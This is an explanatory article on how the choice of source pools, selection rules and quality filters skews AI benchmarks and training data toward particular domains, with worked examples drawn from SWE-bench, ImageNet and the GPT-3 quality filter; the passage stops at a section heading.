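# How dataset selection biases AI benchmarks toward particular domains

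## How selecting data changes what a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers run several models on the same items, compare their total scores, and usually treat those scores as evidence of an ability, such as programming or legal reasoning. Even a large benchmark contains only a tiny part of what people might ask a model to do, so someone has to choose the items. That choice affects which subjects, languages and kinds of work the benchmark covers, and in what proportions. Changing the proportions changes the models' scores and sometimes their ranking.

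The source pool is the collection from which a benchmark's builders take their items, such as old exam papers, a programming forum or a log of what users typed into a chatbot. A selection rule is any criterion, applied by people or software, that determines which items from the pool enter the benchmark. Examples are "drop questions on which two experts disagree" and "keep only what the licence lets us republish". The target population is the set of tasks, users or data that people want to learn about from the score. A domain is a group of items with a common subject, kind of work, language or origin. The domains in this section are subjects and kinds of work, such as writing or coding.

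Published evaluations often don't state their target population. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, draw on guidelines for clinical trials and ask evaluators to specify the population, how they acquired the data, the metric, and how they combined the measurements into one figure. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), in *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox*, separates two quantities that a single accuracy figure tends to conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions, and its margin of error is larger because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that universe. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The larger margin accounts for chance in sampling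 the questions, but not for a selection rule that consistently favors certain kinds of questions, because "similar questions" then means questions that the same rule would have selected.

The ability itself is distinct from both quantities, and nobody can observe it directly. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about it. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy at answering math problems. Selection most directly affects content validity, the part of construct validity that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether the task content represents all important aspects of the phenomenon. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, describes a "reasoning" benchmark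 made up only of arithmetic word problems. Its scores could be perfectly repeatable and still provide no evidence about causal or spatial reasoning.

Adding more items of the same kind would not show which ability a benchmark measures. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why with an old puzzle about induction, which is that the same observations always fit several descriptions. A model that does well on a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions about a text in front of it, or at spotting patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions predict different results only on a different sort of task, such as a research request that needs live retrieval and current legal authority, and a narrow selection rule may exclude such tasks entirely.

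### The objection to general benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric. Its users take it to represent particular tasks or abilities, and a research community adopts it as a shared framework for comparing methods. They criticize benchmarks that the community treats as tests of general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. He walks through a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

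Raji and colleagues argue that every dataset is finite and made by particular people from particular material. An aim like "general language understanding" has no defined limits, so no one can list its parts and check whether a dataset represents them. A good score therefore supports a claim about the tasks in the dataset but cannot by itself support the general claim. Enlarging the dataset does not solve this, because a larger dataset is still finite. They want benchmark builders to target concrete tasks with a clear scope, and researchers to study broad abilities by other means, such as systematic test suites and error analysis.

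Their account of GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of English tasks, shows how selection affects what a benchmark covers. The builders collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then removed candidates mainly for practical reasons: licensing problems, complicated formats, and tasks that models already did too well on. Eight or nine tasks remained, most of them about whether one sentence follows from another or resembles it. The suite did not cover pragmatics (how context shapes meaning) or deal properly with negation. Some of those gaps may have come from the original proposals rather than the filtering, but the practical criteria, which had nothing to do with linguistics, still helped determine which parts of language the test covered.

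Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, make an argument that partly answers this objection. They use the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that served as the main contest in computer vision from 2010 to 2017. They agree that an error rate on ImageNet is not an error rate for image classification in general. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14% worse. But the models kept the same ranking, which also held up well on several other image collections. So the claim that one model classifies images better than another has decent support, even where the absolute error rate has none. This limits the objection, at least for image classification. How far that limit extends depends on whether one model is better than another in every domain or only in some.

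### How acceptance rates set domain shares

Take a pool of $N$ candidates, of which a fraction $p_d$ belongs to domain $d$. A selection rule lets through a fraction $a_d$ of that domain's candidates, its acceptance rate. The domain then contributes $N p_d a_d$ items, and the whole benchmark contains the sum of such terms over all domains. Dividing one by the other gives the domain's share of the benchmark:

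$$b_d = \frac{p_d\,a_d}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j}$$

A domain's share of the benchmark is its share of the pool multiplied by its acceptance rate and divided by the overall acceptance rate. Its share therefore grows if its acceptance rate is above the overall rate and shrinks if it is below. Doubling every domain's rate doesn't change the shares. The benchmark keeps the pool's shares only when all the rates are equal, and ordinary selection rules don't ensure that. A rule can change the shares without mentioning subjects. For example, "Keep questions with one checkable answer" accepts many arithmetic questions but hardly any letter-writing tasks.

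The formula is a case of Bayes' rule. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes et al., 2008) uses the same relation to connect a biased training sample with the underlying distribution.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose the pool has 10,000 candidates: 5,000 writing tasks, 3,000 general knowledge questions, and 2,000 coding and mathematics problems. The rule accepts 2% of the writing tasks (100 items), 5% of the general knowledge questions (150), and 30% of the coding and mathematics problems (600). The last two columns give the scores of two imaginary models, A and B.

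| Domain (invented figures) | Share of pool | Acceptance rate | Share of benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 50% | 2% | 12% | 80 | 60 |
| General knowledge | 30% | 5% | 18% | 70 | 65 |
| Coding and mathematics | 20% | 30% | 71% | 60 | 80 |
| Average with pool shares | | | | 73 | 65.5 |
| Average with benchmark shares | | | | 64 | 75 |

Coding and mathematics make up a fifth of the pool but about seven tenths of the benchmark. Model A leads Model B by 7.5 points on the pool's mix and trails by about 11 on the benchmark's, although neither model has changed. A less lopsided selection rule can also reverse the ranking. With the other two selection rates fixed, B overtakes A once the rate for coding and mathematics passes about 6.9%, not far above the 5% for general knowledge.

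The reversal depends on the models having different strengths. If A had been ahead in all three domains, no mix of domains could have put B first, which is probably part of why ImageNet rankings carry over so well to other datasets. The example also assumes that the selection rule doesn't change a model's score within a domain, but real rules do. A preference for hard items brings in both more mathematics and harder mathematics. Binette and Reiter found that on a test of following format instructions, Llama 2 7b beat Mistral 7b on easy questions, 88% to 80%, but lost on hard ones, 36% to 45%. At those rates, Mistral takes the lead once hard questions make up more than about 47% of the easy and hard questions combined.

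If the builders know the acceptance rates, they can partly undo the shift. Cortes and colleagues analyse the usual correction, which weights each data point by the overall acceptance rate divided by the acceptance rate for points of its kind. Researchers commonly apply it to training data, but the same algebra applies to test items. In the example, each writing item would count 4.25 times, each knowledge item 1.7 times, and each coding or mathematics item about 0.28 times, which restores the averages of 73 and 65.5.

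Reweighting requires a record of the rejected candidates. Every kind of item must also have had some chance of being selected, since no weight can represent a domain with zero items. The 100 writing items would carry half the total weight, so a few unusual ones could move the result. Even then, the weights would correct writing's share of the benchmark but would not restore the kind of writing task that the rule excluded.

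### Bias and specialisation

A benchmark's domain shares are biased when they differ from those of a stated target population. The 71% is therefore a fault only if the target population has a different share of coding and mathematics. If the builders of the invented benchmark had set out to test only those two domains, the other 29% would be the problem. The pool stands in for the target population and may represent it poorly. A pool from a site for fiction writers would contain too much writing for most purposes, and a selection rule that favoured code could then bring the benchmark closer to its target. Some builders instead want an even spread across many dissimilar categories, which can conflict with matching what users do.

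The same data can be well chosen for one claim and biased for another. Reynolds holds that validity belongs to a particular inference from a score, not to the test itself. The contest version of ImageNet, for example, had 1,000 categories, and *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, counts 118 dog breeds among them. Only three categories came from the branch for people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who count 120 breeds, say the curators included so many to make the task harder, because telling similar breeds apart requires attention to fine detail. That choice makes sense for testing claims about fine distinctions, but it distorts the result when the claim is about image classification in general.

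The share of items given to each domain matters even in a specialised benchmark, because a speciality has domains of its own. The chapter *Validity* describes a test of "coding ability" that consists of completing Python functions. Although every item is about code, the test underrepresents coding because it leaves out debugging, system design, documentation and code review.

### What "quality" can mean

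Benchmark builders commonly aim to keep the good items, and few would write down a rule that favours mathematics over letter-writing. But *Datasets* concedes that nobody can say in simple terms which data suit which use. A good item may have a correct answer key, clear wording, or a prestigious source such as a professional exam. It may also be difficult, or resemble something that people need done. These criteria can conflict. A question that every model fails may be hard, or its answer key may be wrong. A vague request from a real user scores badly for clarity but well for usefulness.

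The same problem arises with training data. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) splits the quality of training text into 11 dimensions, including separate ones for language, knowledge, difficulty and factual reliability. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) lists three rival tests of quality, which are whether the text improves a model's performance on some task, whether proficient speakers accept it as valid language, and whether it is free of toxic or offensive sentiment. It cites a case where two of these tests conflicted, in which careful filtering of the training data improved performance on later tasks but also made the model more likely to produce toxic text.

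Selecting questions for difficulty can produce different benchmarks depending on how difficulty is measured. NIST estimated how hard the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark in biology, physics and chemistry, were for 22 language models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned, and chemistry was the hardest subject for the models. A builder who kept the questions that were hard for the models would therefore probably end up with more chemistry than one who used the writers' labels.

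To keep ImageNet's labels reliable, its builders discarded images on which the human labellers disagreed. Freiesleben and Zezulka list this among the steps that can limit diversity. A picture of one obvious object passes such a filter more easily than one of a cluttered street, however skilled the labellers are.

Builders can inspect a rule about agreement between labellers, but many now have a language model judge quality instead. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) warns that it is unclear how such a model gets from the criteria in its instructions to its judgements. A builder who asks for "high-quality" items may therefore not know which meaning of quality the filter applied, let alone what share of items it accepted in each domain.

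## Convenient and reused sources of test data

Benchmark developers can only select items that are in their source pool, and convenience often influences which pool they use. Exam papers come with answer keys, older benchmarks with published scores for comparison, and well-run software projects with tests that check programs automatically. Choosing data because it is easy to obtain is called convenience sampling. In this section, "domains" means research tasks, fields of application and, for programming, the software projects that supply the items.

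### What 445 benchmarks drew on

*Measuring what Matters*, a review published in November 2025, counted how often benchmark builders sample this way. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded where the items came from and how the builders chose them. Many builders combined several methods.

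| Sampling method | What the builders do | Used at least in part | Only method used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Take data that is readily available | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Targeted | Define a range of tasks and deliberately pick items within it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Filter a larger collection by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | Define a range of tasks and draw items by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

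The first row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Its results section reports that 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it alongside other methods, for a total of 39.3%, but its recommendations give 27.0% as the total. The other rows fit the higher figure better. If 47.6% of benchmarks used a single method and the rest used at least two, the column should add up to at least 152%. With 27.0% in the first row, it adds up to only about 146%, so the lower figure can be right only if the reviewers recorded none of these methods for some papers.

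Neither figure is very reliable, because the reviewers often disagreed about sampling. Two reviewers independently coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers. Their agreement across 30 multiple-choice questions averaged a kappa of .524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but kappa for the sampling question was only .122. The team counted two answers as agreeing if the options both reviewers ticked made up more than 30% of the options either ticked. Even by that lenient test, they agreed about sampling on only about 56% of the papers, and the kappa formula sets chance agreement at 50%. Agreement was higher, at .561, on the question about where items came from, so the figures on reuse are more reliable.

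Many of the benchmarks reused existing material. Builders wrote new items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, took data from existing benchmarks for 42.6%, and generated items with a language model for 31.2%. Human exams and other existing sources supplied items for 38.2%. Another benchmark was the only source for 7.7%. The paper later gives 38.2% as the share that reused benchmarks or exams, which can't be right if 42.6% took data from existing benchmarks.

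A benchmark built from a reused source inherits choices that were made for other purposes. The review's example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable by hand. A benchmark made of AIME questions therefore contains few awkward numbers, and a high score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with, according to the review. Counting the subjects a benchmark covers would not reveal this gap, because problems with easy and hard numbers both count as mathematics.

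Writing test items from scratch avoids inheriting the choices behind an existing source, but the items are then limited to what their writers come up with. The review discusses GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems whose makers gave the writers varied starting prompts. It considers GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but is more cautious about treating the results as evidence of "logical reasoning".

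Fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-language request. The review's checklist for builders recommends random sampling, or stratified sampling, which draws items from each category separately. The review covers conference papers, so it can miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are very widely used.

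### Borrowing between research communities

Heavy reuse of datasets is older than language-model benchmarks. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues traced it across machine learning from 2015 to 2020. They took their data from Papers With Code, a website that catalogued papers and the datasets each one used, and grouped the papers into 133 research tasks, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers and 49,008 dataset uses, counting each dataset in a paper as one use.

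To measure how far a research community concentrates on a few datasets, they borrowed the Gini coefficient from the study of income inequality. If a community uses $n$ datasets and dataset $i$ appears $x_i$ times, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{j} x_j}$$

The numerator adds up the differences in use between all pairs of datasets. Multiplying the result by $n/(n-1)$ corrects for small numbers of datasets. A value of 0 means the community uses all its datasets equally, and 1 means it uses only one. If a community has four datasets and uses one 70 times and the others 10 times each, the numerator is 360 and the denominator is 800, which gives 0.45, or 0.60 after the correction. By 2020 the median research task also had a coefficient of 0.60.

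Koch and colleagues also estimated that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each community. Concentration grew more slowly in language processing than elsewhere, and whether it grew there at all depended on how they specified the statistical model.

One study compared where each dataset originated with where researchers used it. In the median research task, 57.8% of uses involved a dataset that another task's community had created. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in natural language processing. Although 62.5% of the distinct datasets used in the median task had been made for that task, researchers used them less often than the borrowed ones.

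Image generation was an extreme case, since only 7.49% of its papers evaluated models on datasets developed for that task. Researchers often used ImageNet, which was designed for object recognition. As a result, they tested image generation models on its many dog breeds, which had been included for reasons unrelated to generating images.

Datasets from twelve institutions, most of them Western, accounted for over half of the 43,140 dataset uses that Koch and colleagues could trace to an institution. They had to leave out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image collections, for lack of a record. With those included, seven institutions would have accounted for over half.

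These figures describe how researchers use datasets but don't give the shares of subjects or languages inside them, so a community could in principle concentrate on one dataset that represents its target population well. Koch and colleagues see good reasons for some concentration, since a shared test makes results comparable and some data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, is available only to a few institutions. They also decline to call borrowing a fault, partly because their records don't show whether researchers relabelled a borrowed dataset for its new purpose or used it unchanged.

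### Molecules and citations in graph learning

Graph learning is the branch of machine learning that works on networks, which consist of nodes joined by edges. The nodes and edges may stand for atoms and chemical bonds, papers and citations, or components and wires. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field's standard tests favour flat diagrams of molecules. They would rather see tests based on chip design, relational databases, and combinatorial optimization, which covers problems such as planning delivery routes.

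They object to the molecules partly because a flat diagram records which atoms bond with which but not how the atoms are arranged in space, and many chemical properties depend on that arrangement. They also criticize the academic citation networks that recur in these tests, because the papers' wording may predict their subjects better than the citations between them. Convenience also affects which data gets used. Social networks would be a natural subject, but the companies that hold the data often can't share it because it is sensitive.

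The supply of datasets only partly explains the bias. The Open Graph Benchmark, a widely used suite, already contains some large datasets that the critics consider more useful, but researchers have given them lower priority. The critics suspect this is because the more elaborate models scale badly to large networks. So even a suite with a reasonable mix of datasets can give a narrow picture if researchers report results on only part of it.

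*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) repeats the complaint and offers an alternative suite of 38 datasets that includes social networks, electronic circuits and weather forecasting. Several people worked on both papers, so the second isn't independent support for the first. The complaint also depends on a view about which applications matter. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues say that small flat molecules are relevant only to minor niches of chemistry and drug discovery, but a chemist working in one of those niches would choose a different target population.

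### How a GitHub issue becomes a test item

SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Its 2,294 items come from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. An issue is a report of a bug or a request for a change, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) and *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) extend the benchmark and describe how the selection works.

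The builders look for an accepted pull request that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They separate the repair from the new tests, recreate the software environment from the time of the pull request, including the correct library versions, and run the tests before and after the human repair. The item qualifies only if at least one test fails before the repair and passes after it. The model then receives the issue and the unrepaired code. It succeeds if its own repair makes the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed.

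This procedure gives an objective score, but it also strongly affects which projects are included. It excludes projects without automated tests, as well as changes that no test captures, such as a clearer manual or a better design. Old environments also had to be recreated by hand, which was too slow to be practical for many projects. Doing this for SWE-Gym, a similar dataset with 11 projects, took over 200 hours. The 12 projects chosen were popular, and Vergopoulos and colleagues observe that popular projects tend to have better documentation and more orderly issue reports. All 12 are libraries, meaning code that other programmers build on, rather than applications that people run directly.

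Vergopoulos and colleagues automated the slow step with SetupAgent, which uses a language model to work out how to install a project and run its tests. They published how many projects remained after each stage. For their SWEE-Bench, they started with the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages. Of the 3,800 that had a usable code repository and a permissive licence, 2,377 had a suitable pull request. SetupAgent succeeded with 514 of those, and 366 supplied items for the benchmark, under 5% of the original list.

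Vergopoulos and colleagues built a companion set, SWA-Bench, from applications only. They applied the same rules to packages and applications, but 75% of the packages that reached the licence check passed it (3,800 of 5,097), while only 53% of the applications did (227 of 427). In a mixed pool, the licence requirement would shrink the share of applications. Technical limits can also reduce that share. In three of the five application failures they examined, the instructions described testing only inside Docker containers, a kind of isolated software environment that SetupAgent did not support.

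In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a human-validated subset of SWE-bench (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It has 500 items from the same 12 projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 46% of them, and the other eleven projects average about 5% each. If a model improved by 10 points on Django items and nowhere else, its total score would rise by 4.6 points. To get the same rise without Django, it would have to improve by about 8.5 points across all eleven other projects. This imbalance can arise without anyone preferring web software, because a large project that links its issues to fixes and adds a test with each fix produces more candidate items.

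### What happens with more projects

Later benchmarks kept the task and widened the pool.

| Benchmark | Projects | Items | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 12 | 2,294 | Two projects supply over half |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 500 | Django supplies 46% |
| SWE-bench-Live, first release | 93 | 1,319 | The largest project supplies 10% |
| SWA-Bench | 44 | 535 | At most 50 items per project |
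| SWEE-Bench | 366 | 885 | At most 10 items per project |

Zhang and colleagues built SWE-bench-Live from issues dated 2024 onwards and automated the setup so that they can keep adding new ones. Adding up the items in their list of projects by function gives about 31% from tools for building and running software, 21% from AI and machine learning, and 14% from web software. Django is absent, so the web share is far below the 46% or more in Verified. The pool still favours well-known projects, because each needed more than 1,000 stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like) and more than 200 copies made by other users. SWEE-Bench includes less popular projects, with a median of 365 stars compared with about 16,000 for SWE-bench. Every benchmark in the table is limited to Python.

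Zhang and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet inside an agent program called OpenHands, with the same settings, on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live. It resolved 43.20% of the items in Verified and 19.25% of those in SWE-bench-Live. The researchers suggest that developers may have tuned their systems, deliberately or not, to the 12 familiar projects in Verified.

SWE-bench-Live's breakdown of results gives only weak support to the idea that familiarity with SWE-bench's projects raised scores on SWE-bench Verified. Eight of those projects also appear in SWE-bench-Live, where they supply 216 items. The system resolved 22.96% of these and 18.89% of the items from unfamiliar projects. With so few items, this 4-point difference could easily be due to chance, and even on the familiar projects the system scored 20 points lower than on Verified. Django isn't among the eight, so the comparison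 doesn't test whether systems had become especially good at Django.

The size of the repairs is a more promising explanation. The average human repair in SWE-bench-Live changed 3.3 files and 103 lines, whereas Vergopoulos and colleagues report averages of 1.66 files and 41 lines for the full SWE-bench. The system fixed 48% of the issues that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, but under 10% of those that needed changes to three or more files. It may also matter that people had checked the items in Verified for fairness, and that models may have seen its older issues and their solutions during training.

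Vergopoulos and colleagues also ran an agent called AutoCodeRover with three language models on equal-sized samples. Their results suggest that the number of projects matters less than one might expect.

| Model | SWE-bench | SWEE-Bench | SWA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 12.9% | 10.8% |

Going from 12 projects to 366 hardly changed the scores. Moving from libraries to applications lowered GPT-4o's score by 6.4 points, which the paper's headline figure of "up to 40% lower" success expresses in relative terms. Haiku also overtook GPT-4o, but only by 0.6 points, or about three items. Part of GPT-4o's drop may reflect what it had seen in training. On SWA-Bench, it resolved 12.2% of the items from before its training cutoff and 7.2% of the later ones. There was no such gap on SWEE-Bench, which uses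 less popular projects. Within each benchmark, GPT-4o's success had no clear relation to a project's star count, but it failed more often on items with longer fixes.

These models are old by late-2026 standards, and the size of the gaps may differ for current ones. The comparison is still useful for deciding how to widen a pool of repositories. SWEE-Bench added hundreds more libraries and scores barely changed, while the 44 applications in SWA-Bench revealed a weakness in one model that did not show up on the libraries.

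### Whether skill at fixing issues carries over

Every item in these benchmarks asks for the same kind of work, a repair for a reported issue. People nevertheless often read the scores as a measure of programming ability in general. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested that reading. Most of them work at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. They took a single version of Django and built three tasks from it:

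- Method generation: write the body of a function from its name, its description and the surrounding file.
- Method completion: write the second half of a function, given the code before it.
- Program repair: find and correct a function that the researchers had broken, using the error report from the failed tests.

The test set has 359 items, and an answer counts as correct if it passes Django's own tests. Another 341 problems, added for contrast, come from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained algorithm puzzles.

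They then tested seven publicly available models that other groups had trained on records of AI agents resolving issues. All seven started from open Qwen models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. The table shows each model's change in score, in percentage points, relative to its starting model.

| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
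| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model's score rose on SWE-bench Verified. In the 28 comparisons on the other four tests, scores fell 18 times and rose 10 times. Six of the 10 gains were in method generation, so the improvement may transfer slightly to that task, but the gains are small and each model had only one attempt per item. The drop in repair is more surprising, because correcting a broken function seems similar to fixing an issue.

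Shibaev and colleagues also trained two of the Qwen models on one Django task at a time. Scores on the trained task rose in all six cases, by 5 to 23 points. Scores on the remaining tasks fell in 13 of 18 comparisons.

This should be read cautiously, partly because the seven models had learned to work as agents, searching through files and running commands, and the Django tasks gave them no such tools. Two of the models sometimes failed to follow the instructions for the new tasks, which probably accounts for some of the largest drops. The models are also small. Shibaev and colleagues accept that much stronger models tend to do better on most tasks, and their warning is about comparing models with similar scores or models trained for one benchmark. In one such comparison, even before any extra training, Qwen3-32B beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified by 23.0% to 7.0% but lost on method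 completion by 43.5% to 60.2%.

The study tests transfer between kinds of task, so it can't show how much Django's 46% share distorts a score. All three new tasks come from Django, and their results suggest that familiarity with the project is not enough for a skill to transfer from one task to another. To isolate the effect of the project mix, a study would need to keep the issue-fixing task and compare success on Django with success on other projects of similar difficulty.

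### Where SWE-bench Verified stands now

OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It audited 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 problems, concentrating on those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems (at least 82) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the benchmark's problems and solutions in training.

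Neither complaint concerns the mix of projects, and SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, also consists of issues to resolve. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's items were broken.

SWE-bench Verified is still in use. In August 2026 Shibaev and colleagues still described SWE-bench as the most popular benchmark for testing language models on software engineering. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch runs only the 484 of the 500 items that it could validate on its own computers, so a practical constraint has narrowed the selection further, long after the benchmark was built.

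In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for such cases. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset where one exists. Leaderboards could also report a separate score for each project, which would show how much of a model's total on Verified comes from Django.

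## Quality filters on training text and the writing they prefer

After collecting a source pool, developers often run a quality filter to keep what a person or a model rates as good. Researchers have studied these filters most closely on training text, the web pages and books used to train language models. Because the filters in this section select training text rather than benchmark questions, they show how a quality rule can change the shares of different domains but do not prove that any benchmark is biased. Here "domains" means the topics and formats of texts and, in one study, the kinds of places the writers come from.

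### How a quality classifier works

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It contains a lot of boilerplate, stray code and abuse, and far too many pages for people to check. Developers therefore train a classifier, a small program that learns to sort documents into two classes. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

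1. Choose a trusted reference set, such as Wikipedia or a collection of books, and label everything in it good.
2. Take a random sample of raw web text and label everything in it bad.
3. Convert each document into numbers, for example counts of its words and short phrases, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Give every web page a score from 0 to 1 and keep the top-scoring fraction, such as the best 10%.

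The classifier learns only from labels that say which group each document came from, not whether it is true, clear or useful. It can use any difference between the groups to tell them apart, including subject, tone and length. In step 2, even an excellent web page counts as bad because it was in the web sample.

If the classifier is as accurate as possible and sees equal numbers from both groups, its score for a document $x$ is

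$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two $p$ terms say how common such a document is in the reference set and on the web. Suppose news reports make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while chemistry articles make up 1% and 0.1%. The news reports score 0.67 and the chemistry articles 0.91, although the reference set has ten times as many news reports. Personal blog posts, at 2% of the reference set and 20% of the web, score 0.09. The score therefore measures how much more typical a document is of the reference set than of the web, and a well-written blog post can fail because of its genre.

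### Whose writing the GPT-3 filter scored highly

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined the filter that OpenAI used for its 2020 language model GPT-3. OpenAI had not released the filter, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description, using a reference set and a contrasting sample from Common Crawl. The reference set combined equal amounts of Wikipedia, books, and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to in popular posts. The rebuilt filter classified about 92% of unseen text correctly.

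The reference set already leaned towards certain writers. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites provided 75% of the documents, and the largest sources were mainly British and American news outlets. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and less likely to come from rural areas.

To see how the filter treated other people's writing, the researchers assembled a corpus of 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 on the newspaper websites of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers are useful because they are all the same kind of publication, and each can be matched to official data about its school, ZIP code (postal area) and county. The corpus includes only schools that used one website template and kept an archive, so it isn't a random sample. Teachers probably also shaped some of the articles.

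The researchers first ran a regression on 10,000 opinion articles to estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. An article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and an article about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5. Together, the traits explained about a third of the variation in scores.

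A second regression covered the average scores of 968 schools.

| Difference between schools | Change in average score, in points |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| 10 points more adults with a college degree in the ZIP code | +0.6 |
| Median home value in the ZIP code twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

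Each effect is modest, but they add up. The regression predicts a gap of about 14 points between two schools of the same type. The first has 2,000 students and is in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. The second has 250 students and is in an entirely rural county, where 15% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000.

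These traits explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so they poorly predict how any single newspaper scores. The regression also didn't account for article topic, so students at the first school might score higher partly because they write more about national politics. Even so, a filter with a strict cutoff would let through more of their writing.

Gururangan and colleagues then compared the filter's scores with three other standards of good writing, starting with factual reliability. They found no statistically significant difference in scores between about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones.

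They also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The correlation with the examiners' grades was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience, scored about 70 points lower than essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are.

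The last comparison used Pulitzer Prize-winning books. The winning poetry and plays scored lower than the winning fiction and nonfiction, and even lower than a collection of self-published novels. These results make it hard to treat the filter's score as a measure of general quality. However, OpenAI didn't design the filter to check facts or judge poetry, and Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that examiners and prize juries have their own biases.

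### Filtering out text unlike the reference set

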